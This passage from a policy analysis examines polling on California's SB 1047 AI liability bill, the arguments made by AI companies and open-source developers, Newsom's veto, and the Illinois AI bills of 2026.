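
The liability item, though, described the bill too broadly. It did not mention precautions, so read literally it described strict liability, which the bill would not have imposed. Some respondents may have assumed that the condition about "appropriate precautions" in the first question still applied. The item also did not mention a user who commits the harm, although the supporters' case about cyberattacks and weapons would have made respondents think of one.

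The first question may therefore be better evidence on liability, even though it found less support. It mentioned only two of the bill's provisions, mandatory safety tests and liability for developers who had not taken precautions, and it gave the arguments for and against the bill. The 59 percent who said yes were agreeing to something close to a negligence rule for catastrophes, along with safety testing.

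Neither the Chamber's question nor the main Colson–Ball question contains the word "liability". The Chamber's question described fines, and Colson and Ball's described civil actions by the attorney general. Ball's involvement is therefore not direct evidence for the 70 percent figure. Opponents of liability never presented their own best case to voters alongside a question about liability alone.

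The July respondents were also less likely to say their state legislators should vote for the bill (47 percent) than to say they supported it (59 percent). Another 15 percent said legislators should vote against it, and 38 percent were not sure. Opposition fell as well, and among people who chose a side, about three in four favoured the bill on both questions. People seem to have been less willing to tell legislators how to vote on a bill they had just learned about than to say whether they liked it.

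### Undecided voters and the two figures of 80 percent

By early August, support for liability had apparently risen from 70 to 80 percent in four weeks. The margin of error for a difference between those two polls is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the cause doesn't seem specific to liability, because support for the other parts of the bill that appear in both sets of results rose by almost the same amount. Support for safety measures went from 74 to 83 percent, cybersecurity from 73 to 83 and emergency shutdown from 73 to 82.

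A fall in the number of undecided respondents could account for much of this. The share who neither supported nor opposed the bill as a whole dropped from 22 to 10 percent. Support rose by 6 points and opposition by 5, so support among those who chose a side fell from 75 to 72 percent. People may have made up their minds, or the AI Policy Institute may have changed the answer options or made "not sure" harder to choose. Its release does not list the options for either question and gives no opposition figure for liability, so the 80 percent is weak evidence that anyone changed from opposing liability to supporting it.

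After the veto, an article in The Guardian cited the 80 percent figure and reported that support for the bill in statewide polls "rose over time". It described the provision as holding developers liable if they had not taken appropriate safety measures, a condition that AIPI's summary of the poll question leaves out. The late-August figure of 70 percent for the whole bill may reflect real growth in support, but without the opposition figure, it could equally reflect another fall in the number of undecided voters.

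Another 80 percent figure came from YouGov's national poll, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. YouGov offered no "not sure" option, and respondents split 80 to 20 in favor of signing. When AIPI had asked Californians almost the same question in July, with that option, 52 percent said sign, 14 percent said veto and 34 percent were not sure. Excluding the undecided, 79 percent of AIPI's respondents wanted Newsom to sign. The two polls covered different populations, and YouGov's respondents had heard only the sponsors' description of the bill, but the missing option could explain nearly all of the 28-point difference in support.

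In the text of its release, Economic Security Project Action accurately described the 80 percent as the share of registered voters who wanted Newsom to sign. The claim became "80% of Americans support" the regulation on *Help spread the word!*, a campaign page for recruiting influencers to post videos before the governor's deadline.

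## How do the results compare with what AI companies and open-source developers argue?

Opponents of SB 1047 had better arguments than those in the Chamber of Commerce's poll. They said that the law should target harmful uses of AI rather than the models, that developers can't control what others do with open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), that liability would leave the industry to a few large firms, and that the matter belongs to Congress. When AIPI's polls presented versions of these arguments alongside the supporters' case, more people sided with the supporters. But the polls included little about whether developers can control how others use their models, which matters most for liability over misuse.

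### The opponents' arguments and the replies

The trade group Chamber of Progress opposes the bill in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* and argues for regulating uses of AI. It takes an example from Dean Ball, the critic who later wrote a poll with AIPI. In the example, a hacker who speaks broken English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email from a water plant's IT director, then uses it to steal passwords. The request looks innocent, and the hacker wrote all the malicious code. Ball compared going after the developer to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers used a Mustang. Other critics wanted laws against particular uses. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he would love to see rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

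Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that other California bills already dealt with such uses. The comparison with cars also has a weakness, because a model, unlike a Mustang, can refuse to help with some crimes, and its developer largely decides how well it does so. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, wrote to Governor Newsom that safety plans at companies like itself could greatly reduce misuse by others. Few safeguards would catch Ball's email, but under the final bill a developer who had taken reasonable care and met the other duties would have faced no penalty.

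Both camps sometimes misdescribed the bill. The start-up incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings explained that perjury requires a statement the speaker knows to be false. The legislature later dropped the perjury clause. Wiener, answering Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed, but even the final, softer bill allowed some suits before any harm occurred.

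Developers of open-weight models objected more specifically to being responsible for copies they don't control. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, warned that they would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li objected to the shutdown requirement because a company can't switch off copies of its model on other people's computers.

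The amendments addressed Li's objections more fully than Askonas's. The final bill required a shutdown switch only for models that the developer controlled. It also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a covered model as a developer with duties of their own. Under the May version, Brookings notes, people could alter somebody else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. But Brookings also reports that a determined person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. That is far below the $10 million threshold, so a court could still ask whether the original developer had been careless to release the model at all.

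The argument about concentration concerns the same models. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment in small businesses. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, predicted that it would reduce access to the most advanced work in the field. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded Answer.AI and Fast.AI, objected to "undue burdens" on development. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, sympathised with the aim of making developers accountable, but pointed out that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers may also train large models.

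Supporters replied that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. That threshold meant it did not regulate ordinary start-ups directly, but small firms also build on models that big ones give away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would deter small businesses from using open models to compete with larger rivals. If Meta had stopped releasing its models for fear of lawsuits, those businesses would have lost out even though the bill imposed no duties on them. According to ThePrint, Meta said in its own letter that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

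OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it wanted AI safety regulated federally. In its letter to Wiener, it said that biological, chemical and nuclear risks concern national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

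In its letter to Newsom, dated the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic accepted that federal law might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bill's approach premature. Anthropic then offered support in return for amendments, and after the legislature adopted many of them, Amodei wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic counted liability among the benefits. Developers would share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and the quality of their safety plans would affect how much they owed. At least one leading developer therefore publicly accepted a form of what most poll respondents wanted.

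### How voters judged the arguments

Several AIPI polls asked people to choose between positions in this dispute. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* describes the earliest of these questions, from AIPI's September 2023 survey.

| Poll | Closer to the bill's supporters | % | Closer to its opponents | % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 (national) | Against open-sourcing powerful models | 47 | In favour of it | 23 |
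| AIPI, July 2024 | Agree most with the supporters' arguments | 57 | Agree most with the opponents' | 16 |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2024 | Enforce safety standards before any harm | 69 | Hold companies liable only after a catastrophe | 17 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 2024 | Agree more with the supporters' arguments | 54 | Agree more with the opponents' | 28 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 2024 | Worry more about bad actors | 54 | Worry more about concentrated power | 31 |
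| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 2024 | California should lead if Congress does not act | 47 | Only the federal government should regulate | 34 |

More people agreed with the opponents when one of them helped write the poll questions. In July, AIPI's version of their case accused supporters of fear-mongering, and 16 percent agreed with the opponents. In September, when an opponent helped, the case was about concentrated power, current harms and the need for national rules, and 28 percent agreed. The samples differed, but AIPI's own summaries of the opposing case probably made it look weaker than it was.

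Ball's strongest result was on the federal argument, which cut the supporters' lead to 13 points. The question was fair to both views, since it mentioned congressional inaction and the patchwork of "confusing" state laws. That result matters less now because OpenAI has stopped opposing state laws of this kind.

The result on concentrated power is harder to interpret. A voter can worry more about terrorists than about Big Tech and still believe that liability would strengthen Big Tech. Pollsters asked which danger was worse, but not whether the bill would reduce one by increasing the other. Many voters probably don't suspect companies of supporting regulation for their own benefit. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31 percent thought they were acting out of self-interest.

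In the August question, 17 percent chose Anthropic's position, which AIPI summarised as liability only after a catastrophe. Choosing either answer was compatible with making a company pay for a disaster, and the disagreement was over whether the state should step in earlier. Anthropic also wanted more than lawsuits after the event, since its letter welcomed a legal duty to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it.

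### The open-weight developer's case

The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) 2023 question on open-sourcing comes closest to testing the complaint about control, but AIPI asked whether companies should release powerful models, not who should pay if someone misuses them. AIPI acknowledges that it simplified the wording because few respondents would know what a model's "weights" are. About 30 percent chose neither side, so many people apparently had no view. According to AIPI, in the poll that found 73 percent support for making AI companies liable, 65 percent said that keeping AI away from bad actors was more important than providing its benefits to everyone. That suggests little sympathy for open release, though someone who would restrict it might still think it unfair to hold a developer responsible for a stranger's changes.

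The July 2024 poll mentioned that laws like SB 1047 might burden open-source developers most, but it didn't explain why. Respondents weren't told that a stranger could remove even good safeguards from a released model for a few dollars, or that the developer couldn't recall that copy. They also weren't told the counterargument, that a company that knows these risks can choose not to release the model. Their answers therefore can't show whether the public thinks a developer's lack of control excuses it or makes the release itself careless.

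The polls did only slightly better at testing the argument for regulating uses of AI. Colson and Ball included the claim that AI laws should focus on current harms, but combined it with other objections. No question in the table asked people to choose between punishing the user and holding the developer liable.

Most tech workers in the July survey supported liability for catastrophic harms, although they might be expected to sympathise more with developers. In the tables by group that the Future of Life Institute published, 73 percent of them supported it and 11 percent opposed it. AIPI's *New Poll*, the release on the survey, puts their support at 60 percent, 10 points below that of voters overall, but this seems to be a mistake. The 60 percent comes from a question on mandatory testing, which 23 percent of tech workers opposed.

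The tables don't give the number of tech workers, but it can be roughly estimated because each overall result is a weighted average of tech workers and everyone else. Support for a new state AI division was 71 percent among tech workers, 51 percent among others and 53 percent overall, which implies that about one respondent in ten worked in tech. Rounding makes any single estimate imprecise, but the questions together suggest 80 to 140 tech workers. If weighting widens their margin of error as much as it does for the full sample, the margin is about 14 to 18 points. A 62-point lead is well outside that margin, but the group is too small for a reliable comparison with other voters. "Works in tech" also covers far more people than those who train AI models.

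### Why majorities did not decide the outcome

The legislature mostly voted in line with the polls. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly's initial count in August was 41 to 9. But before the veto, lawmakers conceded points that had clear majority support in AIPI's polling. In early August, 56 percent of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it. Within weeks, the legislature removed it and narrowed the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred, as Anthropic had asked.

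After that, the bill's fate depended on Governor Newsom, and its opponents concentrated on him. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist to press him for a veto, and that Y Combinator had hired one with close ties to him. Eight of California's congressional Democrats also urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill. The public record doesn't show how much any of this influenced Newsom.

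Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether someone was using it in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles the argument for regulating uses, but the first would support a broader law than SB 1047. Newsom rejected the argument that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

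Newsom's veto message mentions neither liability nor open-weight models. It mainly objected to the bill's cost threshold, which none of the polls mentioned, including the Colson–Ball question, the most balanced of them. The polls therefore don't show whether voters preferred a law based on cost or on risk. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

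Newsom also had little reason to fear voters. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent said that a state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16 percent said less likely. AI still ranked low two years later, when only 6 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine The Argument put it among their top two issues, although 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity to extinction (Jain, 2026, *NEW POLL*). Yet in a Fox News poll published just before that survey began, 77 percent called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Both results can be true, because people can consider an issue urgent when a pollster raises it and still base their vote on other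 concerns, such as the cost of living.

In the Institute for Family Studies experiment, Trump and Harris voters both leaned towards candidates who favoured liability for harm to children, which suggests that AI could matter more in some races. Toscano and Stone varied the candidates' positions at random, so they didn't have to rely on people predicting their own behaviour, as AIPI did. But every respondent learned the candidate's position on AI, which few voters would know in a real election, and harm to children is probably the most sympathetic case for liability. The result shows that liability can win votes once voters notice it, though The Argument's poll suggests that they seldom will.

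California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) compares it with a similar Illinois bill and describes both as requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These duties make it easier to see what a developer promised, but they don't require the developer to pay for harm that a user causes.

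### Illinois in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides again in Illinois, where the dispute was once more about liability. OpenAI backed SB 3444, a liability shield that state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Munis (2026) writes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed more than $1 billion of property, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. A developer that had published a safety plan would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

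Under that rule, SB 3444 would have protected a developer that had merely been careless, even after a catastrophe for which SB 1047 would have penalised it. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that companies would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

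Voters preferred liability to a similar shield by 42 points in the 2025 poll by Demand Progress. Even allowing for that question's slanted wording, the gap is so large that supporters of a shield would need much better arguments to win a majority.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required public safety plans and reports of catastrophic incidents, and made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As Munis describes it, the liability provision covered harm to children, so it would not have settled who pays after a terrorist attack. Bos, of the trade group NetChoice, opposed strict liability in a separate Illinois bill on chatbots, calling such standards impossible to meet.

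Neither company's first choice became the state's main AI safety law. In May both testified for SB 315, a transparency bill modelled on California's, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that OpenAI might have seen where the politics were heading. OpenAI had also reversed its 2024 argument for federal rather than state regulation. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, praises state laws for creating "a de facto nationwide approach" while Congress fails to act (Beecher Local, 2026, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*). By August OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

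Small companies still argued that regulation would concentrate the industry. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, told legislators that SB 315's outside audits would be an expensive burden. The law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but Kudon expects more companies to cross that threshold as the industry grows.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July. The law requires yearly audits, though NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that these check whether companies follow their own standards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Schweikert reports that late amendments, which Anthropic and others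 helped shape, made clear that the law creates no civil liability. Someone hurt by a criminal's use of an AI model would therefore have to sue under older law, such as negligence.
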